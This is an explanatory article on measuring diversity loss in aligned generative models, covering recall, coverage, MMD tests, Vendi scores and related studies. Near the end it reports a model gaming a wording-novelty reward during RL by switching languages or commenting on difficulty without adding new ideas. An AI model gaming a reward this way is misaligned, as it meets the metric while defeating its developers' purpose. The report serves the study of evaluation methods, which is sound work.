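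recall at λ = sum over outputs of min( p(y), q(y)/λ )

An output counts fully if the model gives it at least λ times its reference probability, and proportionally less if the probability is lower. In the earlier example with outputs A to D, alignment cut C's probability from 0.2 to 0.037 and D's from 0.1 to 0.018. The aligned model's exact recall against the base model is still 1, but its recall at λ = 0.5 is 0.81. This version requires output probabilities, which evaluators can rarely compute for whole images or stories, so most use the balls instead.

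Coverage has the opposite weakness, as the near-identical cats showed. In *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) tested both kinds of loss on ImageNet models. When they removed classes from a set of generated images, 100 at a time, coverage fell sharply and density stayed nearly constant. When they raised the guidance strength of a diffusion model, which makes the images within each class more alike, coverage barely moved. Their own measure, Recall Entropy, which compares the distances among generated images with the distances among reference images, changed markedly. A steady coverage score after alignment is therefore weak evidence that variety within each kind of output has survived.

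Fox and colleagues also argue that density approaches 1 for any model as the sample size and k grow, which holds if the reference distribution gives some probability to everything the model produces. They found that density rose with realism on ImageNet but fell with realism on CIFAR10, using human judgements collected by Stein and colleagues. Density is therefore a doubtful replacement for precision, even though it is less sensitive to outliers.

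### When blur looks like lost diversity

All four scores depend on the embedding, because it determines which outputs count as near. Naeem and colleagues scored spectrograms of generated spoken digits with a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Recall was 0.029 and coverage 0.020, although the recordings included many different digits. With an untrained network with random weights, the scores were 0.572 and 0.653. The ImageNet network could not usefully distinguish the spectrograms, so its scores looked like those of a model that had lost nearly all its diversity.

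Even with an embedding that suits the data, low coverage can reflect lost quality rather than lost diversity. In *DistillAlign*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a fast "student" video generator learns to imitate a slower "teacher". They made 256 videos with each model, from 16 prompts and 16 random seeds, and used k = 5. One partly trained student produced blurry videos and had a coverage of 0.020. They then added heavy noise to its videos and had a fixed teacher model remove it, which sharpened the picture while keeping much of the scene. Coverage rose to 0.326. A sharper student scored 0.324 before and after the same process. The first student's low score came mostly from blur, although some of the improvement may reflect variety that the teacher added while redrawing the videos.

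Li and colleagues draw balls only around the teacher's videos. This keeps the region to be covered the same for every student, so their scores are comparable. It also means an isolated bad video can't create a huge ball that contains the teacher's videos, as the outlier at 20 did on the line. The same choice suits alignment, with the base model in the teacher's place. However, coverage scores measured against different teachers are not on a common scale.

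With the balls fixed in this way, coverage differed between models with similar quality scores. Three finished students of the same teacher scored between 84.2 and 84.8 on VBench, a suite of automatic video-quality tests.

| Student | VBench | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Forcing | 84.38 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Self-Forcing | 84.21 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DistillAlign | 84.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

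Self-Forcing and DistillAlign have almost the same precision, so the gap in their coverage is good evidence that they differ in diversity. Causal-Forcing has lower precision and coverage than either, and its low coverage could partly reflect videos outside the teacher's range. If the samples were independent, the ceiling for coverage would be about 0.97, so even the best student misses a substantial part of what the teacher produces.

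### Precision and recall for text

The same scores work for text once a network has turned each text into an embedding. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) reported that instruction-tuned language models had higher precision and lower recall than pre-trained ones, and that larger models had higher recall. When the models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, adding examples to the prompt raised both scores for the instruction-tuned models until they plateaued, but the pre-trained models still had higher recall.

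Verine and colleagues used this method to compare ways of training a model to write stories. Their reference was WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts with human-written stories. They embedded 2,000 human stories and 2,000 generated ones with GPT-2 Large, an older language model, and set k to 4. Ordinary training of a small model, Olmo-1B, gave a precision of 81.4% and a recall of 8.9%. A training method that favours words to which the model already assigns high probability raised precision to 99.3% and cut recall to 0.2%. A method designed to favour recall raised it to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged at 81.3%. The differences between methods are informative, but the absolute values are hard to interpret because two sets of human stories would not score 100% against each other either. A recall of 8.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks 91% of human variety.

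The team also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of the next word is. Raising the temperature always increases entropy, but recall often stayed the same or fell. In most contexts only a few words fit. On a set of programming problems, fewer than 0.1% of the words and word fragments in the vocabulary carried 90% of the probability. A higher temperature moves probability to the rest, which adds variety that human texts don't have. Recall then stays low, but a score computed from the outputs alone could rise.

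For computer code, where tests can check each answer, Verine and colleagues replaced the balls with success rates. Precision is the chance that a single sampled program is correct (pass@1). Recall is the chance that at least one of 100 sampled programs is correct, minus pass@1. By these measures, reinforcement learning raised the precision of Llama 3.1 models and lowered their recall.

Subtracting pass@1 can make "recall" fall even when the model can still solve exactly as many problems. If training raises pass@1 from 20% to 40% and the success rate in 100 tries stays at 60%, "recall" halves from 40% to 20%. The team's results on MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming tasks, show the reverse error. Adding pass@1 to "recall" gives the success rate in 100 tries.

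| Training of Olmo-1B | Precision | Recall | Solved in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.0% | 36.6% | 78.6% |
| Recall-oriented (c-Div) | 30.1% | 46.1% | 76.2% |
| Recall-oriented (λ-PR) | 6.4% | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The model with the highest recall solved the fewest problems, so it is safer to compare models by success rate than by recall. The recall-oriented methods can still work, since they raised a larger model's success rate in 100 tries from 47.8% to as much as 51.6%.

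### Recall after preference training of an image model

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured recall against a base model. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) to score well on PickScore, a network that predicts which of two images people will prefer. The standard algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of images for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

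Their own method, DRIFT, changes GRPO in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a subset with similar rewards, leaving out the extremes. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training. It also gives a bonus to images that differ from the rest of their group according to DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgements of similarity.

The evaluation used 40 prompts with 40 images each. Recall was computed with the base model's images as the reference and k = 10. DreamSim diversity is the average squared distance between images from the same prompt.

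| Model | Recall | Vendi score | DreamSim diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M (base) | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| CADS | 0.70 | 75.7 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| GRPO | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.08 | 39.1 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| DRIFT | 0.17 | 44.0 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Recall alone couldn't show that GRPO had narrowed the model, because a change of style can also drive recall to zero. The Vendi score (an effective number of distinct images) and DreamSim diversity don't use a reference, so a style change that shifted every image in the same way would leave them largely unchanged. Both fell by 40% to 50%, so the model very likely did lose diversity. The KL penalty, with β at 0.001, did little to prevent this.

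DRIFT preserved more of the base model's range than GRPO did but still lost most of it. Its advantage in recall also depended on the setting. When the reward was HPSv2, another network that predicts human preferences, DRIFT had a recall of 0.088 and GRPO with a KL penalty had 0.090. Liu and colleagues did not report precision, and the reward is not an independent check on quality because they trained the models to raise it.

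CADS (Condition-Annealed Diffusion Sampler) requires no training. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding while the base model generates an image, gradually reducing the noise as generation proceeds. Its Vendi score was higher than the base model's, but its recall was only 0.70. This suggests that CADS produced more varied images overall but missed some of the variety in the base model's images.

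That interpretation depends on what the base model would score against a fresh sample of itself. Its listed recall is 1.0000, with a standard deviation of zero, and its FID against the reference is 0.00 in a larger evaluation. According to the appendix, the reference images come from the base model and all models used identical random seeds. The appendix doesn't explicitly say that the base model's images served as their own reference, but they almost certainly did, because two independent samples would differ by chance and their FID wouldn't be zero. Any set of images has a recall of 1 against itself, since each image sits at the centre of its own ball, so the 1.0000 can't be used to estimate the noise floor.

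A fairer ceiling would come from a second set of base-model images, made from the same prompts with new seeds. If that set had a recall of 0.95, CADS would be missing about a quarter of what recall can detect, but if it had a recall of 0.70, CADS would have no measurable loss. The other models would need new seeds too, because a diffusion model that has barely changed tends to turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image, and these near-copies raise recall. GRPO's recall of 0.07 would be a severe loss under any plausible ceiling.

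Comparing two trained models gives better evidence that extra variety can differ from the original variety, because both are measured against the same reference. In the larger evaluation, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore. DRIFT had a much higher DreamSim diversity than GRPO with a KL penalty (0.63 against 0.47), but both had a recall of 0.34, and DRIFT's images were further from the base model's by FID (22.1 against 18.1). DRIFT's images therefore differed more from one another without recovering more of what the base model could produce. Part of the diversity gap is probably due to DRIFT's training, which rewards DreamSim distance directly.

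## What does an MMD test show when it finds a difference?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions, computed from the pairwise similarities of their samples. Unlike recall and coverage, it comes with a statistical test that estimates the noise from the samples, so an evaluator doesn't have to work out separately how a perfect model would score. If the test finds a difference between a base model and its aligned version, that is good evidence that their output distributions differ, but not that the aligned model lost anything, because MMD also rises when a model becomes more varied or when two equally good outputs swap probabilities.

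### Similarity within and between models

A kernel is a function k(y, y′) that measures how similar two outputs are. Formally, there must be a way to describe each output by a list of features so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the kernel. With p for the base model and q for the aligned model,

MMD² = (average k within p) + (average k within q) − 2 · (average k between p and q)

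The "within" averages are over pairs of independent outputs from one model, and the "between" average is over pairs with one output from each model. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero. The formula also equals the squared distance between the two models' average feature lists.

The simplest kernel is exact match, which is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that with this kernel, squared MMD equals the sum of (p(y) − q(y))² over all outputs. In the earlier four-output example, alignment changed the probabilities of A to D from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.540, 0.405, 0.037 and 0.018. The chance that two outputs match is 0.3000 if both come from the base model, 0.4573 if both come from the aligned model and 0.3467 if one comes from each. Squared MMD is therefore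 0.3000 + 0.4573 − 2 × 0.3467, or about 0.064. The table compares this with two other changes to the same base model.

| Change | Squared MMD | Chance that two outputs match (base: 0.30) | Effective number (base: 3.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.064 | 0.46 | 2.44 |
| A and C swap probabilities | 0.080 | 0.30 | 3.60 |
| All four become equally likely | 0.050 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

If all four outputs are equally good, the swap is harmless, yet it produces the largest distance. Making the outputs equally likely increases diversity, but the distance is nearly as large as for the narrowing caused by alignment. The match rates distinguish the three cases, since outputs match more often when a model narrows. MMD adds the two within-model averages, which hides the direction of the change, so they are worth reporting separately.

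The ranking also depends on which kernel the evaluator chooses, because the kernel determines which differences count. If A and C are paraphrases and the kernel treats them as identical, squared MMD is 0 for the swap and 0.018 for alignment.

### The permutation test

Two samples from the same model rarely give an MMD of exactly zero. The permutation test checks whether the observed value is larger than chance would explain:

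1. The evaluator states a null hypothesis, which is that both models have the same output distribution on the chosen prompts.
2. They sample outputs from both models and compute squared MMD.
3. They pool the outputs, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes and compute squared MMD again. They repeat this many times, often 1,000.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which squared MMD is at least as large as in the real samples.
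5. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis.

If the null hypothesis is true, the two models' outputs are interchangeable, so the real arrangement is as likely as any shuffle of them. The test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis at most about 5% of the time. With enough samples, even a tiny difference gives a very small p-value, so the p-value doesn't measure how much the models differ. It also isn't the probability that they are the same.

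Power is the chance that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the models differ in some specified way. It depends on the kernel, the number of samples, and the size and kind of difference. Suppose four samples from the base model are A, B, C and D, and four from the aligned model are all A. There are 70 ways to split these eight outputs into two groups of four. In 10 of them, one group contains only A, which gives the same MMD as the real samples, and no split gives a larger one. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or about 0.14, so with this few samples the test doesn't reject, even if the aligned model has collapsed completely and only ever produces A.

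### Checking which language model a company is running

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check whether companies selling access to open language models were running the published versions. A provider can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights at lower precision) without telling customers. The team used a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or word fragment). An exact-match kernel would work poorly because long answers almost never repeat word for word.

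They first tested the method on models they had altered themselves. The alterations were quantisation and watermarking, which biases a model's word choices so that software can later recognise its text. The original and altered models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages for up to 50 tokens, with an average of 10 continuations per passage from each model. The test's median power was 77.4%. For these results, they estimated the noise by sampling the original model repeatedly instead of shuffling, but shuffling gave the same trends.

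In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, one of Meta's open models, on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. After a single pass over the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on code had changed how the model continued Wikipedia passages, although the test couldn't show whether the continuations were worse.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine providers. They flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's, because their outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights at each of two standard precisions. For one prompt, three continuations from Perplexity began with nearly the same book reference, while three from the original model differed much more. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign of lower entropy, based on reading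 the samples. The test would also have flagged Perplexity's endpoints if their outputs had been unusually varied.

A large MMD didn't reliably mean a large difference in skill either. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs of models had a large MMD even though both models solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

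The Hamming kernel can also miss a loss of diversity, because its features record which token appears at each position but not how tokens combine. Suppose the base model produces "red car", "red bus", "blue car" and "blue bus" equally often, and the aligned model produces only "red car" and "blue bus", half the time each. Each word is as common at each position as in the base model, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero, although the effective number of outputs has fallen from 4 to 2. With the exact-match kernel, squared MMD would be 0.25.

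### More sensitive tests and permitted changes

Later methods can detect much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and compare the average log probabilities that the provider returns with it. They made 290 variants of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher value when comparing the original with an altered model than when comparing the original with itself; guessing gives 0.5. The Hamming MMD test reached 0.670, a test based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and the new method reached 0.915 at about a thousandth of the cost.

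The new method could detect one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. Such a small update is unlikely to have removed much skill or diversity, so a detectable change can be far smaller than a harmful one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) goes further and tests the null hypothesis that the model's parameters have not changed at all.

A developer who compares a base model with its aligned version already knows that training changed the weights and almost certainly changed the output distribution. Rejecting the null hypothesis that the two distributions are the same therefore mostly shows the developer that the sample was large enough to detect the difference. The test is more informative for an outside customer, who can use it to find out that a supposedly fixed model has changed.

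A more useful null hypothesis would allow for intended changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for commercial endpoints, where an honest provider may use a different temperature, penalise repetition or add its own instructions to the prompt. Its null hypothesis is that the answers come from the advertised model under one of these permitted settings. The researchers ran the model under 16 to 19 configurations and set each test's threshold high enough to tolerate all of them.

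This made the older tests much weaker. In simulated audits of 200 short answers, a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to a different model. Adapted versions of the Hamming MMD test and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected the substitution. The new method first adjusts for a change in temperature, then counts the answers that would still be surprising from the advertised model. It detected the substitution in 33% of audits for one model and 89% for another.

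The same approach could in principle test whether an aligned model differs from its base only in intended ways. Developers would have to list the intended differences and produce examples of them, and the test would probably lose power as the list grew.

Researchers can also test one property at a time. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared features of generated reviews, news stories and tweets, including sentiment and variety of vocabulary. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a single number in two samples, so a rejection at least shows which feature changed. Testing many features produces more false alarms, so the team divided the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, for example, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for each. Researchers still need to know the direction and size of a difference in vocabulary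 before they can call it a loss.

### KID and CMMD for images

Image researchers usually report MMD as a score, without a test. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced, is the squared MMD between Inception embeddings with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³

where x · y is the inner product of two embeddings and d is their length. Because of the cube, KID compares skewness, or lopsidedness, as well as the means and covariances that FID uses. Unlike FID, KID has an unbiased estimator.

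Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings and a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

with σ set to 10 and the result multiplied by 1,000. With exact knowledge of both distributions, this kernel gives zero only if they are identical. KID doesn't have this property, since it is zero whenever all the averages up to third order agree.

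To compare the scores with human judgement, the researchers generated images for 1,633 prompts with Muse, a text-to-image model from Google, and with a version of Muse that stopped refining its images early. Raters preferred the full model's images in 92.5% of comparisons and the early-stopped version's in 6.9%. FID and KID both gave the full model a worse score, while CMMD gave it a better one (0.721 against 0.951, where lower is better). This is evidence that CMMD can track image quality, but the comparison didn't test whether it detects lost diversity.

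The mathematics of MMD gives reason to doubt that the test would detect a moderate loss. Suppose embeddings have 100 independent, normally distributed dimensions, and alignment reduces the standard deviation of each from 1 to 0.9 without changing the mean. With σ at 10, the average similarity is 0.372 within the base model, 0.448 within the aligned model and 0.408 between them. Because the between-model average is almost exactly halfway between the other two, the terms nearly cancel and squared MMD is only 0.0036. The within-model averages differ by 0.076, about 21 times as much.

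Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, identifies this cancellation as a general weakness of MMD in high dimensions. In simulations with 100 dimensions and 100 samples, a test based on KID had less than 25% power to detect reductions in spread of 5% to 25%. *Cursive* (2026) cites Chen's finding that KID tracks the severity of such reductions only weakly. Chen's alternative, ZID, combines several kernel and graph statistics and still uses a permutation test to decide whether there is any difference. It reports the direction of a change in spread separately, based on the difference between the two within-set similarities. On two diffusion models, ZID correctly identified the effect of strong guidance as a loss of diversity.

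CMMD can also get worse when diversity improves. In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) flatten a diffusion model's distribution to make rare kinds of image more common. They point out that CMMD penalises this deliberate departure from the data. With the image model DiT, CMMD worsened from 0.550 to 0.609 while the Vendi score rose from 13.45 to 13.86, although the gain in diversity is uncertain because each Vendi score had a reported uncertainty of about 0.7. The objection is right in principle, but CMMD and the Vendi score both improved with SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, perhaps because the original models were already too narrow compared with the reference photographs.

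### When the test finds no difference

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that alignment did no harm, because the test may have had little chance of finding the harm. Power varied widely in Gao and colleagues' results. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt, the Hamming test always detected 8-bit quantisation of Llama-3 70B, but it detected quantisation of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time and of Gemma-2 9B only 6% of the time. It gave false alarms 5% or 6% of the time when the team compared an unaltered model with itself. For the two smaller models, a result of "no significant difference" is therefore almost equally likely whether or not the model has been quantised.

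Gretton and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how two distributions differ, no test can guarantee detecting the difference at a fixed sample size. Their argument applies to diversity collapse. For example, an aligned model might be able to produce only 10,000 images, each drawn once from a base model that never repeats itself. An evaluator who draws 100 images from the aligned model has a 61% chance of seeing no repeats. Without repeats, those images look exactly like a fresh sample from the base model, even though the aligned model has lost nearly everything the base model could produce.

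More commonly, an MMD test can miss the loss of rare outputs. If 1% of the base model's answers are of some unusual kind, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples contain none of them, and no test could then detect that the aligned model never gives such answers. MMD is especially insensitive to rare outputs because it squares the differences in probability. With an exact-match kernel, losing one answer that had a probability of 1% adds at most 0.0002 to squared MMD, while moving two percentage points of probability from one common answer to another adds 0.0008.

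A power calculation makes a negative result informative. The evaluator first chooses a loss that would matter, such as a model losing half the unrhymed poems from its poetry. They remove that share of unrhymed poems from a large collection of base-model outputs, draw samples from the altered and unaltered collections, and run the test. They repeat this several hundred times with fresh samples, using the same kernel, prompts and sample size as in the real comparison. The power is the proportion of runs in which the test rejects the null hypothesis.

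If the power is 90%, a negative result in the real comparison is reasonable evidence against a loss of that kind and size. If the power is only 8%, the evaluator needs more samples or a different kernel. Developers must still decide how large a loss they can accept. They also need a separate power calculation for each kind of loss, because a test that reliably detects missing unrhymed poems may not detect that all the poems have become slightly more alike.

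## Do scores computed from the outputs alone measure real diversity?

Unlike MMD, which compares two sets of outputs, several scores measure how varied a single set is. They suit stories and open-ended chat, which often have no obvious reference distribution. If such a score falls after alignment, the outputs have probably become more alike in whatever the score compares, such as wording or topic. But the score can also fall because the answers got longer, because the evaluator sampled fewer of them, or because the base model produced more nonsense than the aligned one.

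### Counting phrases and comparing meanings

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams, so it is 1 if nothing repeats. Long texts inevitably reuse common words, which lowers the score even when the style of writing stays the same. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing instead by the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce. For C draws from a vocabulary of V equally common items, that number is

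V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 words drawn at random include about 95 different ones, and 1,000 include about 632. The plain score, which divides the number of different words by the total, falls from 0.95 to 0.63, while EAD stays at about 1. Real writing uses some words far more often than others, so EAD only partly corrects for length.

Self-BLEU also measures wording. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures n-gram overlap, and self-BLEU averages that overlap between each output and the rest of the set. A high self-BLEU means low diversity.

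To compare the meanings of texts or images, an evaluator can embed every output and compute the mean pairwise distance. Another option is to group the outputs by meaning and count the groups. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many acceptable answers, does this with a classifier, trained on human judgements, that decides whether two answers are equivalent. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of four jokes about programming. Two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug", so the set contains three distinct jokes.

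### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, showed how to turn pairwise similarities into an effective number. For n outputs, the evaluator fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, where each output has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the similarity function is a valid kernel, the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1. The score treats them as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy:

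Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ )

If the outputs form groups of exact copies and the groups have nothing in common, each nonzero eigenvalue is one group's share of the outputs.

Suppose a model produces four two-word phrases, and the similarity of two phrases is the share of positions at which their words match.

| K | red car | red bus | blue car | blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
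| red bus | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| blue car | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| blue bus | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Their entropy is 1.04, so the Vendi score is 2.83. All four phrases are different, but they count as fewer than three because they share words. The next table compares this set with three others.

| Four outputs | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
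|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car (four times) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| red car (twice), blue bus (twice) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| red car, red bus, blue car, blue bus | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| red car, blue bus, green van, white taxi | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

The Vendi score is 1 when all the outputs are identical and n when they are all unrelated. The two middle rows show the example that the Hamming MMD missed, in which a model stops mixing colours and vehicles freely. Mean pairwise distance also misses this loss, because it doesn't depend on whether colour and vehicle vary together, but the Vendi score falls from 2.83 to 2.

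Averaging over pairs also becomes less sensitive as diversity grows, as Friedman and Dieng point out. If a model produces m unrelated kinds of output equally often, the mean distance between two outputs is 1 − 1/m. Going from 16 kinds to 8 halves the Vendi score of a large sample but lowers the mean distance only from 0.94 to 0.88.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of topics in a set, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, and how different the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best measure was Graph Entropy, which is based on a network linking the texts. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did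 worse than both. Su and colleagues advise against using it, yet many studies of alignment depend on it, including Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3. The benchmark used single sentences and very large sets, so the ranking of measures may not hold for sixteen long answers to one prompt.

### Within a prompt and across prompts

The choice of outputs to compare matters as much as the formula. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured diversity within a prompt and across prompts. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. To measure diversity within a prompt, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the results. To measure it across prompts, they scored one set of 500 summaries,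 one for each post.

The team measured wording with EAD and meaning with mean pairwise distance. A third score, for logical difference, rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and falls when one implies another. The RLHF model scored much lower than the SFT model on wording and meaning within a prompt, and slightly lower across prompts. The two models' logical scores did not differ meaningfully in either case.

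To test whether the reward model alone could explain the loss of diversity, Kirk and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. The chosen summaries were at least about as diverse across prompts as ordinary SFT summaries, which suggests that the RL training itself made the model's summaries of different posts more alike. Raising the KL penalty further reduced the diversity of summaries for the same prompt.

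The study compared RLHF with SFT, not with the base model, and its result concerns short summaries. This evidence is narrower than the claim it is often cited for, that alignment reduces diversity. In initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, the team saw no meaningful differences. They suspected that the scores work best on short texts and that the longer answers of RLHF models distort them.

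Later studies found losses in longer texts too. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured the diversity of meaning in stories that begin "Once upon a time". Instruction-tuned models wrote much less diverse stories than their base models, and larger instruction-tuned models were generally less diverse than smaller ones. Asking a model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, still left it less diverse than its base model.

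*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence of sameness across prompts. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, from the base model to the final aligned one, continued human stories from *The New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and a public website. The human endings from the magazine differed clearly in style from those of the other two sources. In the final model's continuations, the stylistic differences between the sources were more than 90% smaller. The model had adapted little to the kind of story it was given, and an evaluator who scored each prompt separately could easily miss this.

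### Longer answers can look more alike

Aligned models tend to write longer answers, and Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that common diversity scores penalise them for it. Distinct n-gram scores fall as texts get longer, and embeddings can blur the differences between long texts because they represent every text with the same number of values.

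The team compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks, sampling 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. They computed entropy from each model's next-token probabilities. The exponential of the per-token entropy is the effective number of choices at each step. Total entropy measures uncertainty over the whole output, including where it will end. The table shows the results for stories.

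| Model | Choices per token, base | Choices per token, aligned | Total entropy, base | Total entropy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

Gemma's total entropy rose by 29% even though each token became much more predictable, because its stories became longer. The published figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,100. By this measure, alignment made Gemma's stories more diverse. However, total entropy counts every rewording as a different output, so a long story with a fixed plot and many interchangeable adjectives can have a higher total entropy than a short story with several possible plots.

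In base models, longer outputs usually had less entropy per token, which suggests that they became repetitive. Instruction tuning weakened or reversed this pattern in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the extra length of an aligned model's answers is not just padding.

Cheng and colleagues then used a regression to relate entropy to differences in meaning, which they measured by mean pairwise distance. On the regression's scale, the distance rose almost three times as steeply with entropy per token in the aligned models as in the base models. The team concludes that aligned models turn randomness into differences in meaning more efficiently. Yet at equal length and average entropy per token, the aligned models' answers were still more alike in meaning. Length can therefore exaggerate a loss of diversity, but it doesn't explain all of the loss in these models. Cutting all answers to the same length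 before scoring would reduce the distortion but would also discard any variety in how the longer answers end.

### Small samples can hide large losses

A Vendi score can't be higher than the number of outputs in the set, so a small sample can hide a large loss of diversity. Suppose a base model produces 1,000 unrelated kinds of answer equally often, and its aligned version produces only 100. A sample of 16 answers contains 15.9 different kinds on average for the base model and 14.9 for the aligned model, a drop of about 6%, even though the aligned model has lost 90% of the kinds.

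Larger sets help, but the Vendi score may keep rising as they grow. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) prove in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected logarithm of the score increases with sample size. On photographs from ImageNet, COCO and FFHQ, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the most an exact calculation can handle with the kernel they used. A Vendi score is therefore meaningful only for a stated sample size, and an evaluator should use sets of the same size for the base and aligned models.

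Comparing sets of equal size, Farnia and colleagues found that images from existing generators consistently scored lower for diversity than real test images. One cause they propose is that the training set is a finite sample and is less diverse than the distribution it came from. If an aligned image model's outputs are less varied than real photographs, part of the shortfall may therefore come from its base model.

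### New wording without new ideas

"Buy it on Amazon" and "Amazon is where I'd look" share only one word but give the same advice. Scores based on wording count such answers as diverse, and RL can reduce the number of ideas while barely changing the wording. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Llama models with GRPO and a reward for quality, then tested them on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Distinct answers per prompt | Distinct 4-grams |
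|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before GRPO | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B before GRPO | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B after GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% |

The smaller model lost 61% of its distinct answers, but its 4-gram score barely changed. In the larger model, variety of wording rose while variety of meaning fell. Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that Olmo 3's diversity collapsed in meaning but not in wording.

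Using a wording score as a training target causes further trouble. In one experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the quality reward by the share of an answer's 4-grams that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. This helped somewhat on chat prompts, where the number of distinct answers rose from 2.28 to 3.59 in otherwise comparable runs. On competition maths problems, however, the model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or remarking on how difficult the problem was, which added rare 4-grams but no new approach. Average accuracy on a single try was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% with ordinary GRPO.

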